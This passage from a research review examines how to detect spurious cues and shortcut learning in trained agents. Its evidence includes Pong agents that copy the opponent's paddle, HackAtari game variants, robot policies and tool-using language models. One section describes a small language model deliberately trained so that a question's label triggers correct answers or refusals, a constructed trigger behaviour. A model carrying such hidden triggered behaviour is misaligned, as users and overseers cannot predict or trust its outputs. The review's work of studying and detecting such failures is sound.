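| Suggested rating | 0.878 / 0.814 | −0.011 / 0.817 | 0.760 / 0.820 |
| One sentence or eight | 0.891 / 0.822 | 0.594 / 0.825 | 0.827 / 0.823 |

The repeated sentence is the most instructive case because a test that only removed the sentence would have missed the model's reliance on it. Without the sentence, the model that had learned to use it scored slightly higher than its control. When the researchers reversed the cue, so that eight sentences went with bad images, the model's score fell from 0.891 to 0.594. The model could judge the photographs well, but it relied on the length of the text when the two conflicted.

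A sweep can therefore miss a shortcut if it only weakens the cue. It may have to continue until the cue is wrong more often than right, which for the lamp at the fork means p above 0.5. At p = 1, the lamp always points the wrong way, so the lamp-follower would score zero.

The control models hardly changed under any of these tests, which is good evidence against a false alarm. The effect of the letters is small enough that differences between training runs might explain it. But on the same photograph, changing B to A raised the rating by 0.108 points in the model with the planted cue and lowered it by 0.004 in the control, so the letters probably had some effect.

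Li and colleagues also tested the model before reinforcement learning, when it already followed suggested ratings. It scored 0.823 when the suggestions were helpful and −0.315 when they were reversed, so reinforcement learning hadn't created this weakness. Training with shuffled suggestions removed it, while training with informative ones left it in place. An experimenter who tested only the final model might have wrongly concluded that reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

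Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, went further and deliberately built a generalization failure into a small language model. They taught it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. At first the model played each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A-labelled questions, and the model came to play Alice almost every time. Averaged over five seeds, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B.

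The questions were identical, so neither difficulty nor missing knowledge can explain the fall. A model like this could be used to calibrate tests, since any test that varies the label should detect the failure. But Barzdukas and colleagues say that their constructed failure may not resemble those that arise naturally, and detecting such an obvious failure would be little evidence that a test can detect subtler ones.

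### A tag that triggers web searches

*Spurious Tool Use* applies the same approach to an agent's choice of tools. The researchers trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths questions. The model could search the web, which helps with the factual questions, or run Python code, which helps with the maths. It earned a reward for a correct final answer, whichever tools it used.

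In each experiment, the researchers attached a tag to all the factual questions and none of the maths questions. One tag was a made-up web index number, another was the word "reference" in brackets, and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them gives any information about whether a question needs a search, but an agent could learn to search whenever it saw a tag.

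The test is a paired one. The agent receives each maths question twice, with and without the tag, and the measure of the shortcut is

rise in searches = search rate with the tag − search rate without it.

The question is the same both times, so its difficulty cancels out. The table gives the results for questions from DeepMath, which also supplied the training questions, and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems the agent hadn't trained on.

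| Tag | Rise in searches, DeepMath | Rise in searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web index number | 19.9 points | 39.2 points |
| Answer instruction | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| "Reference" | 7.7 points | 20.1 points |

The model showed almost no rise before training, and agents trained without tags showed a rise of at most 1.8 points. The tags therefore didn't cause searches just by being unfamiliar.

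Accuracy often changed little even when the cue changed the agent's behavior. On GSM8K, the web index number raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%, but accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. The agent could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. An experimenter who varied the tags and recorded only accuracy would have seen a nearly flat curve. The answer instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6% on GSM8K. It also lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 8.6 points, but agents trained without tags lost 5.2 points there too, so the shortcut probably caused only part of that loss.

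### Why some tags had no effect

The researchers also did the reverse, attaching tags that suggest computer code, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to the maths questions. If the agent had learned to run Python whenever it saw such a tag, it would have done so on tagged factual questions, but the tags had little more effect on it than on the control agents.

One difference is that the agent had learned only one of the two tasks well. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. Perhaps a tag can become a trigger only for a tool the agent has learned to use. But the code tags might also have been weaker cues in themselves.

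To separate these explanations, the researchers swapped the tags. Code tags on the factual questions, which the agent did learn, raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and search tags on the maths questions raised needless use of Python by at most 2.2 points. A strong shortcut seems to have required both a well-learned tool and a tag whose meaning suited it. The image-rating results also suggest that meaning matters, since a claim about the source had far more effect than an arbitrary letter. The evidence about learning is weaker, because it comes from one task that the agent learned and one that it didn't, and these differ in many other ways.

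A further experiment removed the shortcut by changing the reward. The agent lost 0.5 for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. The tags then raised the search rate on maths questions by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy did not fall. However, the search rate on these questions fell to almost zero with or without a tag. The published scores for these agents cover only maths, where never searching is a good policy, so they don't show whether the agents still searched when a factual question required it.

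### How reliable a cue has to be

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the answer instruction as another training-level sweep, varying how often the instruction accompanied a factual question. At 80%, for example, one in five questions with the instruction was a maths question.

| Tagged training questions that were factual | Rise in searches, DeepMath | Rise in searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
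| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

*Spurious Tool Use* says the drop between 80% and 70% suggests a threshold, but leaves open whether it would also appear with other tags or longer training. Each row comes from a single training run. The two columns come from the same six agents, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

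The table is fairly good evidence that stronger correlations make the shortcut more likely. If the correlation made no difference, the three largest rises would fall in the top three rows only one time in 20. The table is much weaker evidence of a sharp threshold. If each agent either learned the shortcut or didn't, and its chance of learning it fell steadily from 100% in the top row to 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and finally zero, there would still be a 23% chance that, with one agent per row, only the agents in the top three rows learned it. Several seeds at each level between 70% and 80% would help show whether the threshold is sharp.

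Other experiments found very different limits. Exceptions in 2% of stages greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, but the image-rating model learned its cues despite exceptions in about 10% of images. The tool-using agent kept its shortcut with exceptions in 20% of tagged questions. The cost of following the cue may explain some of these differences. If α is the share of training cases in which the cue is wrong, and c is the average reward lost in those cases, then

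average loss from the shortcut = α × c.

An agent that misses a coin in CoinRun loses the whole reward, so c is close to 1, and exceptions in 2% of stages reduce the shortcut's reward by up to 0.02 per episode. A needless search loses very little reward. With the answer instruction, accuracy on DeepMath fell about 3 points more than in the control agents, which is 0.03 in reward. Even with exceptions in 30% of tagged questions, the shortcut would lower reward by only about 0.01 per question. This rough comparison suggests that predicting whether an agent will learn a cue requires knowing both how reliable the cue is and how much reward the agent loses by following it when it fails.

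### Training on the cases where the cue fails

The same reasoning explains why ordinary training can leave a shortcut in place. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a version of it in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training stops at some policy within ε of the best average return. If the cue fails in a share α of the training levels, and α is no larger than ε, a policy that always follows the cue can be within that margin. Training may therefore stop at such a policy, though the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

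They propose training on the levels where the agent has the most regret. Regret is the optimality gap described earlier, the best possible return minus the agent's own, measured on a single level (here, one maze). An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret in mazes with cheese in the corner, but a lot in a maze with cheese elsewhere. If an adversary keeps choosing high-regret mazes, mazes with cheese elsewhere are no longer rare in training. Choosing the mazes with the lowest returns would be less reliable, because some mazes have no solution. Every policy gets a return of zero in those mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them. Their regret is also zero, so choosing mazes by high regret avoids them.

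A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return under any other mix of the same levels, if it can observe which level it is in. Practical methods only approximate such a policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested them in three grid worlds. In one, cheese is usually in the corner. In another, it is usually on a dish. The third has keys and chests. The share of training levels in which the cue failed ranged from 0.001% to 10%.

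With ordinary domain randomization, the agents followed the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until that share reached about 10%. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods did better in most cases. In the corner task, agents trained with any of these methods went for the cheese even when only 1% of the training mazes had it outside the corner. The most advanced combination, which edits high-regret levels to make similar ones and calculates the best possible return exactly, worked well in all three tasks even at 0.001%.

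An exact calculation is rarely available outside such small worlds. The usual substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved on the level so far, which can be badly wrong. In the key task, agents seldom achieved a high return by chance on levels where the cue failed, so this estimate understated their regret there. With it, the level-editing method did worse than domain randomization. Regret-based training also needs some levels where the cue fails. When the cue held in every original training level, the level-editing method could prevent goal misgeneralization only if its edits could create such exceptions, for instance by moving the cheese.

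Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran a test close to a held-out sweep. They froze agents from the corner task, tested each one on 122 mazes with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions, and mapped where it found the cheese. Agents trained with better methods, or with more exceptions, succeeded at more positions. Some improved only partly, and the maps show where they still failed, although each map comes from a single seed.

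## Altered games, images and robot scenes

An ordinary video game may contain spurious cues that nobody planted. To test for one, an experimenter can change a single feature of the game, such as an opponent's behaviour or the colour of a ball, and run the trained agent on the altered version without further training. This can break correlations that no amount of added noise would break. But these tests usually compare only two conditions, so they don't produce a response curve.

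### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that slide up and down, and the first to 21 points wins. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's.

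Delfosse and colleagues test for this shortcut with a version of the game called "lazy enemy". They don't have the source code, so their program overwrites values in the game's memory. It uses the ball's horizontal speed, stored in one memory cell, to tell when the ball is heading towards the agent. During that time, it keeps resetting the opponent to its previous height, so the opponent stands still until the agent has hit the ball back. The ball still moves by the same rules. If anything, the game should get easier, since the opponent starts each return out of position.

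In Pong, where the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, PPO agents scored 18 in the ordinary game and −15 against the lazy opponent. Earlier work had also found that performance dropped when experimenters hid the opponent.

These agents were trained and tested with sticky actions at a fixed 25% level. Varying that level would probably not have exposed their dependence on the opponent, because sticky actions disturb only the agent's paddle, and the opponent would still follow the ball at 0% or 50% stickiness. For the same reason, training with this noise gave the agents little incentive to watch the ball rather than the opponent.

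### Seventeen altered games

The collection began with *HackAtari* (2024), which offered 50 variations on 16 games, and has since grown to more than 224 variations. The main comparison uses 17 games, with one to four altered versions of each. It includes six kinds of reinforcement-learning agent that learn from the screen image and were trained only on the original games. The table gives some of the scores for three of them: PPO, IMPALA (an algorithm designed for training on many machines at once) and M-DQN (a variant of DQN). Each score is the average of the middle half of the episode scores, which limits the influence of extreme results.

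| Altered version | PPO | IMPALA | M-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 20 → −16 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 95 → −2 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 284 → 15 |
| Breakout, all blocks coloured red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 284 → 261 |
| Freeway, cars stopped at the edge | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 | 34 → 40 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 34 → 0 |
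| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 13,588 → 81 |
| StarGunner, flying enemies stand still | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 | 63,181 → 190,569 |

PPO's score fell in 26 of the 32 altered versions and rose in six. To compare games with different scoring, Delfosse and colleagues subtract what an agent would get by moving at random:

change = [(altered score − random score there) − (original score − random score there)] / |original score − random score there|.

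A random player loses Pong by about 21 points in either version. PPO therefore fell from 39 points above random to 6, a drop of 85%, while IMPALA fell from 30 to 27, a drop of 10%.

Averaged over all the games, every kind of agent did worse on the altered versions. SCoBots, which work from a description of the objects on the screen instead of the image, had the smallest drop, about 20%. IMPALA's average on the altered versions was still above that of expert human players.

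Delfosse and colleagues conclude that network design matters more than the learning algorithm, since IMPALA used a more complex network than the others. But they also describe their PPO agents as having an IMPALA-style network. If that is right, the network can't explain why PPO did so much worse than IMPALA in Pong.

### Human players as a check on difficulty

These scores are evidence of shortcuts only if the altered games are no harder than the originals, which isn't obvious for every version. In BankHeist, for example, the player robs banks and avoids the police, and the altered version has two police cars. All the image-based agents tested on it scored zero.

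Delfosse and colleagues recruited 128 people, none of them selected for being good at games. Each person played one of 15 games and one altered version of it. They practised on the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. People adapted to the changes far better than the agents did.

This is good evidence that the agents' largest losses didn't come from added difficulty, since a game that ordinary people can play reasonably well after half an hour of practice can't have become nearly impossible. The study is less suited to detecting moderate changes in difficulty, because it had only eight or nine people per game and everyone played the original first. That extra practice could have hidden an increase in difficulty. People could also learn while playing the altered version, whereas the agents had stopped learning.

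The human study covers only one altered version of each game, so 17 of the 32 altered versions were not tested with people. In one of these 17, a version of FishingDerby with the fish on different sides, PPO's score fell from 41 to −98.

People also saw different images from the PPO agents, which received each frame in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Standard greyscale conversion gives pure red only about 30% of the brightness of white, so a colour change that a person finds trivial could make an object hard for the agent to distinguish. A matched agent, trained on the recoloured game with the same greyscale input, would be a better check for this than a human player.

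### Wrong cue or unfamiliar picture

Even when an altered game is no harder, an agent may fail because it has never seen anything like the new screen. This differs from relying on a spurious cue. In Breakout, recolouring the paddle and ball cut PPO's score from 391 to 4, but the ball is what a player should watch. An agent that loses track of the ball when its colour changes was attending to the right object but had learned to recognise it too narrowly.

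Recolouring all the blocks changes a much larger part of the screen, yet PPO's score rose slightly. At least for this agent, failure seems to depend on whether the change affects an object the agent needs to find, and the amount of unfamiliar colour is a poor predictor of it.

The results from the two Freeway versions are harder to explain. PPO and M-DQN improved when the cars stopped at the edge and almost stopped scoring in the other version, while IMPALA did the reverse. Dependence on moving traffic can't alone explain this, because stopping the cars should then have hurt the agents in both versions. Perhaps some agents had learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, and so waited forever beside a parked one. This policy would be tuned to its training conditions, like the Frozen Lake policy that steers into a wall.

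In Kangaroo, the alteration also removes a source of points. A mother kangaroo has to reach her joey, and on the way she can collect fruit and punch the monkeys that attack her. An agent that had learned to score only by punching monkeys would score nothing without them. Punching monkeys did earn reward in training, so such an agent would have learned the wrong goal from the designers' point of view without relying on a spurious cue.

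Pong remains the strongest case for a shortcut. The cue was identified in advance, the alteration specifically breaks it, and hiding the opponent has a similar effect. The agent may still be failing because the input is unfamiliar, since the opponent rarely stood still in training while the ball crossed the screen. Attention maps don't distinguish between these explanations, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. Recording where the agent moves its paddle when the ball and the opponent are at different heights would help. An agent that follows the opponent should move to the opponent's height, whereas one failing only because the input is unfamiliar should not consistently move to either height.

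### Object-centred agents

If agents fail because of colours and backgrounds, one remedy is to remove these from the input. Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents with several such inputs, including an object mask, which blanks out the background, and a binary mask, which also removes the objects' colours, leaving only their positions.

| Altered version | Ordinary image | Object mask | Binary mask |
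|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 |
| Pong, lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 |
| Boxing, players' positions switched | 99 → 57 | 94 → −53 | 96 → −65 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |

The masks almost removed the effect of new colours. This supports the view that the ordinary agents failed on recoloured games because the pictures were unfamiliar, since the objects and rules hadn't changed. The masks didn't consistently help when the alteration changed how the game worked or where things were. The masked agents did much worse than the ordinary ones when the boxers' positions were switched.

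The Pong result is surprising because a masked agent can still see the opponent's paddle. Training length may explain it. The binary-mask agents trained for 40 million frames and the ordinary agents for 200 million. Suau and colleagues found in grid worlds that a habit can form late, after an agent has already learned to play well. Testing the ordinary agents after 40 million frames would show whether the mask or the shorter training made the difference.

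Other agents received a list of the objects' positions instead of an image. Two kinds scored 31 and 30 in ordinary Freeway, but with the cars stopped, one fell to zero and the other rose to 41. These lists can also be unfamiliar to an agent, for example when a car has the same position in two successive frames for the first time. Both kinds scored below 40 in ordinary Breakout, where PPO with the full image scored 391, so a small proportional loss partly reflects a low starting point, as with the hoppers trained on random budgets.

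### One filled line in Amidar

Tests of this kind predate HackAtari. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a version of the Atari game Amidar whose state they could change directly. The player moves along the lines of a grid, earns reward for covering each line segment for the first time and has to avoid five enemies. The researchers trained a deep Q-network from the game's usual starting position. When they filled in one line segment before the game began, the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude.

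The filled segment left the player slightly closer to finishing the level, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the fall in performance. The agent could have memorised a route, because the game always began in the same way and the enemies, by default, followed a fixed timetable. A slightly different picture might then have led to one different move, after which the player and the enemies were no longer in the same positions as during training. But the fall alone doesn't rule out the possibility that the network responded badly to an unfamiliar picture.

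The altered start is what Witty and colleagues call an unreachable state, a legitimate position that no sequence of moves from the normal start could produce. They distinguish such states from those the agent could reach but normally doesn't, because an agent with a separate table entry for every state could eventually visit all the reachable ones and learn what to do in each. It would then pass any test made of reachable states without having generalised. Random actions and sticky actions only move an agent among reachable states, so a sweep over levels of either cannot show that the agent has generalised.

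Good generalisation, by their definition, requires two things in every unreachable state s and for every action a:

|q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ and q*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β.

Here q̂ is the return the agent's network predicts, q_π is the return the agent gets by following its policy, and q* is the best possible return. The limits δ and β are small. The first condition requires accurate predictions, and the second requires good play.

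Comparing an agent's predicted return with its actual return helps distinguish a poor prediction from a difficult state. In a position from which no agent could score, a predicted return near zero is accurate, even though the score is low. If the agent predicts a high return and gets almost nothing, it has overestimated the state's value. Witty and colleagues also trained matched agents on each test condition.

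### Changing only the picture

An experimenter can rule out some explanations in advance by altering only what the agent sees. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simple platform game whose rules, movement and rewards never change. It varies the picture along six axes, including the background, the agent's appearance, moving distractors, colour filters and lighting. Each of its 34 pairs of training and test conditions isolates a change along one axis.

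The success rate of PPO agents trained from images depended heavily on which visual feature was changed. New backgrounds and changes to colour or brightness often made it collapse, while changes to the appearance of the character that the agent controlled did comparatively little harm.

The formal argument for their design begins with the agent's behaviour in each true state of the game. Let ξ be the visual setting, s the true state, o an image and a an action. Then

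π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) × P_ξ(o | s).

P_ξ(o | s) is the probability that state s produces image o. An agent facing a pit might jump in response to 95% of the images that show the pit against a plain background but only 60% of those with a photograph behind it. Changing the background then has the same effect on the game as giving the agent a worse rule for jumping. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that the return under setting ξ equals the return of the policy π_ξ in the unchanged game. The proof applies to agents without memory, which react only to the current observation.

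Any difference in score must therefore come from the agent acting differently in the same situations, not from altered physics. But a difference doesn't prove that the agent relied on a spurious cue, because the new picture may just be unfamiliar, or a strong filter may hide the pit from any agent.

Under some visual changes, the agents still moved forward but could not complete the task. Someone looking only at the return might miss this, because the return combines progress with penalties and other rewards. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore also record distance travelled, progress towards the goal and whether the agent finished.

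Success rates need the same care. Suppose an agent just manages to finish every level before time runs out. If a new background slows it by 10%, it will still cover 90% of the distance, but its success rate will fall from 100% to zero. Measuring both distance and success shows that the agent has kept most of its skill but lost enough to matter for the task.

### Robots that should ignore one change and respond to another

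Recent robot policies often use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The models in the next two studies learned by imitation, copying recorded demonstrations without receiving any reward. For such a model, a spurious cue is a feature that predicts the demonstrator's action. These cues come from the recordings rather than the robot's own exploration, so the results don't show how often reinforcement learning produces similar shortcuts. The tests need only a frozen policy, though, so they would work on policies trained either way.

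In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that has to put a named object into a named container. In successful demonstrations, the target fills the view of the robot's wrist camera as the hand approaches, so a model can learn to grasp whatever looks prominent there instead of what the instruction names. The hand also always lifts after closing, so a model can learn to lift without checking whether it has caught anything.

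PerturBot changes the training data in three ways. It inserts distracting objects into the wrist camera's images where they don't affect the correct movement, adds more detailed descriptions of what the robot is doing, and includes random and failed movements with accurate new labels. On 50 test layouts, the success rate was 84%, compared with 42% for ordinary training.

A robot could resist distractors by making less use of its camera images. To detect this, the researchers paired each change that should not affect behaviour with one that should. In one pair, they placed an object near the wrist camera and told the robot to pick up something else, then named that same object as the target. Another pair compared what the robot did after a secure grasp and after an empty one. Each figure comes from 50 trials.

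| Training | Picks the object when told to pick another | Picks the object when told to | Lifts after a secure grasp | Lifts after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68% | 88% | 94% | 82% |
| Ordinary, no wrist camera | 12% | 48% | 90% | 88% |
| PerturBot | 20% | 90% | 92% | 24% |

The ordinary model picked up the prominent object 88% of the time when the instruction named it and 68% of the time when it didn't, so naming the object raised the chance of picking it by only 20 percentage points. With PerturBot, naming it raised the chance by 70 points. Removing the wrist camera gave the best result on the distractor test alone, but the robot then found the named object less than half the time.

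Liu and colleagues combine the two kinds of change in a score that doesn't require running the robot. They give the model an original input and an edited one, and compare the movements it proposes. Let R be the average size of its response to edits that should change nothing, relative to the size of the correct movement. Let S be the average share of the required change that it makes when an edit should alter the movement. With both limited to the range from 0 to 1,

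score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R).

The score is zero both for a model that ignores its input (R = 0 and S = 0) and for one that responds fully to everything (R = 1). Across 36 trained models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well the models avoided shortcut failures on the real robot, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary success rate. Using 1 − R alone gave 0.44 and ranked the robot without a wrist camera above the ordinary one.

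Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations did little to remove the shortcut. Success rose from 42% to 48%, but the robot still went for the distractor 66% of the time. Both the instruction and the prominent object predict the demonstrator's movement in the new recordings, as they did in the old ones.

The same pairing would suit reinforcement learning. In Pong, moving the opponent's paddle up or down without moving the ball should barely change the agent's move, while moving the ball up or down should change it. To calculate S, an experimenter must know the correct change in movement. Liu and colleagues took this from expert recordings, but a game-playing agent would need to be compared with a sound reference policy instead.

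### When a failure is not a shortcut

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, designed a test in which a shortcut leads to a specific wrong action. They trained several vision-language-action models by imitation on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. The camera position revealed the task, so the models could ignore the instruction. In testing, they paired each task's instruction with the other task's camera position. They counted how often the robot completed the instructed task and how often it attempted the task that matched the camera. The table shows averages over three seeds for the largest difference in camera position.

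| Model | Success, pairs as in training | Success, pairs crossed | Attempts the camera's task, pairs crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |

Success rates for both π₀ and SmolVLA collapsed when the pairs were crossed, but π₀ almost always carried out the wrong task, while SmolVLA never attempted it. Inferring a shortcut from the drop in success would have been right for π₀ but unsupported for SmolVLA, even though both had learned from the same demonstrations.

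The cue may have influenced SmolVLA even though its shortcut rate was zero. With a training method that discourages the model from identifying the task by sight, SmolVLA's success on crossed pairs rose from 10% to 73%. The camera position may have interfered with its movements without making it choose the other task. The method might also have helped more generally, since success on the original pairs rose from 62% to 74%.

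A physical robot followed a spurious cue much more often when the cue was stronger. The robot had to put a cup on the left or right, and in training the cup's colour always indicated the correct side. When Gerigk and colleagues swapped the colours, SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour in 17.5% of attempts. Another copy, trained with a coloured towel in the background as a second cue, followed the cues in every attempt. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the difference.

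### Adding levels to an altered task

Most of these tests change a feature completely or not at all, so they can't show how large a change the agent tolerates. For example, two agents may both fail when a game turns red, even if only one of them would also fail at a slight tint. The size of the alteration is also somewhat arbitrary, so it's hard to say whether Pong agents are more fragile than Boxing agents.

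Space Invaders is one of the few HackAtari games with something like perturbation levels. The player shoots at descending aliens from behind protective shields, and the altered versions move the shields one or three pixels to the right. DQN's score fell from 4,173 in the original game to 1,314 with the one-pixel shift and 475 with the three-pixel shift, while PPO's went from 1,406 to 1,533 and 1,158. The original screen is 160 pixels wide, so a one-pixel shift is about half a pixel in the shrunken image. DQN's drop in score after such a small shift suggests it had tied its moves to exact positions on the screen, though its scores varied a lot between episodes. PPO's small changes are within the uncertainty of its scores.

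An experimenter could extend the Pong test by displaying the opponent's paddle a fixed distance above its true position and varying that distance between games, without changing how the opponent plays. An agent that watched the ball should be largely unaffected at every distance. One that copied the opponent's height would keep returning the ball until the shift reached about half the length of its own paddle. Beyond that, it would start to miss, with its paddle too high each time. If unfamiliar input were causing the misses, there would be no reason to expect them to begin at that distance or to fall on the same side.

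## Language-model agents with unreliable tools and noisy data

Many newer agents act through text instead of a joystick or a motor. A language model reads a request, writes a call to a tool such as a flight database, reads the result and decides what to do next. These agents also face different disturbances, such as tools that fail, databases that return inaccurate numbers, and functions that developers rename. An experimenter can vary the severity of each, but the levels are harder to define than when shifting a paddle by a certain number of pixels.

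### Levels for tools and text

The most obvious perturbation level to vary is the rate of tool errors. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects each tool call with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Scores fell noticeably at 0.1 and further at 0.3. *ComplexMCP* (2026) varies the number of irrelevant tools, and several of the four models tested succeeded less often as that number grew. Experimenters can also vary the size of the random error in each number a tool returns, or the share of tool names or of words in the request that they change.

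The same error rate can disturb two tasks to very different degrees. If calls fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At p = 0.1, that is 10% for a task with one call and 61% for a task with nine.

Test results also depend on what the agent can do after an error. If every failure in training is temporary, the agent may learn to repeat a failed call until it works. This strategy still works at higher error rates if the agent has enough calls left, but it fails when a tool has shut down permanently. A sweep over the rate of temporary faults would not reveal this weakness. *Bench2Robust* (2026) therefore separates episodes in which retrying works, episodes in which the agent must switch to another tool, and episodes that it can't complete at all. A sweep over the error rate should keep the proportions of these episodes fixed, and a separate test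 should vary them.

The form of the message should stay fixed too. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) studies how agents behave when they receive the same guidance after a failure, but at a different place in the conversation or with a different retained history.

### A policy trained at one noise level

The closest match to a held-out sweep in this area uses a small PPO policy, not a language model. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) trains the policy in Wellocate, a simulated laboratory, to search for a good protein variant among 160,000 candidates. The agent has 15 rounds of four measurements. Each reading is the candidate's true value plus random error with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value, and about 15% of measurements fail and return nothing. At the end, the agent nominates one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value, which is at most 8.762.

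A high reading may come from a good candidate or from luck. In every round, the agent must choose between testing a new candidate and re-testing one that looked promising.

The policy trained at 7.3% noise on computer-generated landscapes, which are tables that give every candidate a value. Karim and Keon then tested it, without retraining, on new landscapes at half and double that noise. They compared its picks with those of a policy that orders untried candidates at random and with the best of three scripted rules. These rules mostly make small changes to their best candidate so far and re-test a leading candidate at set times.

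| Noise in readings | Value of the policy's pick | Compared with random ordering | Compared with the best scripted rule | Measurements spent on re-tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.65% | 8.11 | +0.45 | −0.04 | 9.2% |
| 7.3% (training level) | 7.91 | +0.40 | −0.06 | 9.3% |
| 14.6% | 7.66 | +0.35 | −0.09 | 9.0% |

When the noise doubled, the policy's picks lost 0.25 in value, and the best scripted rule's picks lost about 0.22, from 7.97 to 7.75. Karim and Keon give each scripted rule its best number of re-tests, so it can stand in for a matched agent. By that comparison, nearly all of the policy's loss comes from the added difficulty. The remaining 0.03 is smaller than the uncertainty in the comparisons.

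The policy's orders suggest that it had not learned to deal with noisy readings, although a curve this steady looks like evidence that it had. It used about 9% of its measurements for re-tests at every noise level, and at the training level 62% of those re-tests only repeated an order that had failed. Re-tests of its three most promising candidates made up 0.3% of its orders. By comparison, a scripted rule with one re-test per round, the best setting for that rule on this kind of landscape, used 24% of its measurements for re-tests.

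The policy could skip confirmation because confirmation helped little at these noise levels. In a separate simulation with scripted rules, one re-test per round was best or tied for best at all three levels. But its advantage over never re-testing ranged from slightly below zero to 0.22, and most differences between neighbouring settings were too small to distinguish from chance. None of the three levels required a clearly different amount of re-testing, so the sweep couldn't show whether the policy had learned when to confirm.

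Other landscapes would make a better test. On data from two real proteins, re-testing became worthwhile only when noise reached about four times the training level for one and eight times for the other. The best candidates in those landscapes are much further apart in value, so one noisy reading rarely puts them in the wrong order. If a sweep ran past those noise levels, a good policy would have to change its behaviour partway through.

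A different kind of disturbance did expose the weakness. Karim and Keon replaced 2% of readings with three times their value, which makes a candidate look better than any real one. The policy's lead over random ordering shrank from 0.40 to 0.09, and it finished 0.21 behind the best scripted rule, which now re-tested three times per round while the policy kept re-testing at its usual rate. I would hesitate to call this a spurious cue, because the designers meant the agent to use high readings. The policy had learned to do that, but not to re-test more often when the readings became less reliable.

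Even that half depended on the training settings. A second policy, also trained on data from one of the proteins, spent 68% of its measurements on re-tests when tested on the other protein and barely beat random ordering. With a stronger incentive to explore during training, the same design spent 3% on re-tests and beat random ordering by 0.50. As with Suau's PPO agents, a setting unrelated to the noise level determined which habit the agent formed.

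### Re-testing when there is no noise

Karim and Keon also gave the task to five language models, with no further training. Three (Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1) used 75% to 94% of their measurements on re-tests, and all five made worse picks than the trained policy on the same landscapes.

The three models apparently re-tested because they ran short of new candidates to try, rather than because they were too cautious about noise. With one version of the prompt and no noise in the readings, they still spent 53%, 93% and 88% of their measurements on re-tests. Giving them a list of untried candidates cut that share sharply, while a summary of their readings or a description of how the landscape worked changed it by at most five points.

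Nobody trained these models at a known noise level, so this isn't a held-out sweep. But at zero noise, testing the same candidate again adds no information, so frequent re-testing there can't be a sensible response to noise.

### Training with different error rates

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied the rate of tool errors across training runs. They used TravelPlanner, a task in which a language model plans a trip with six search tools, subject to a budget and other constraints. During training, each tool call had a fixed probability of returning a message that the tool was not available. They trained three-billion-parameter models at error rates from 0% to 10%, then tested all of them without tool errors.

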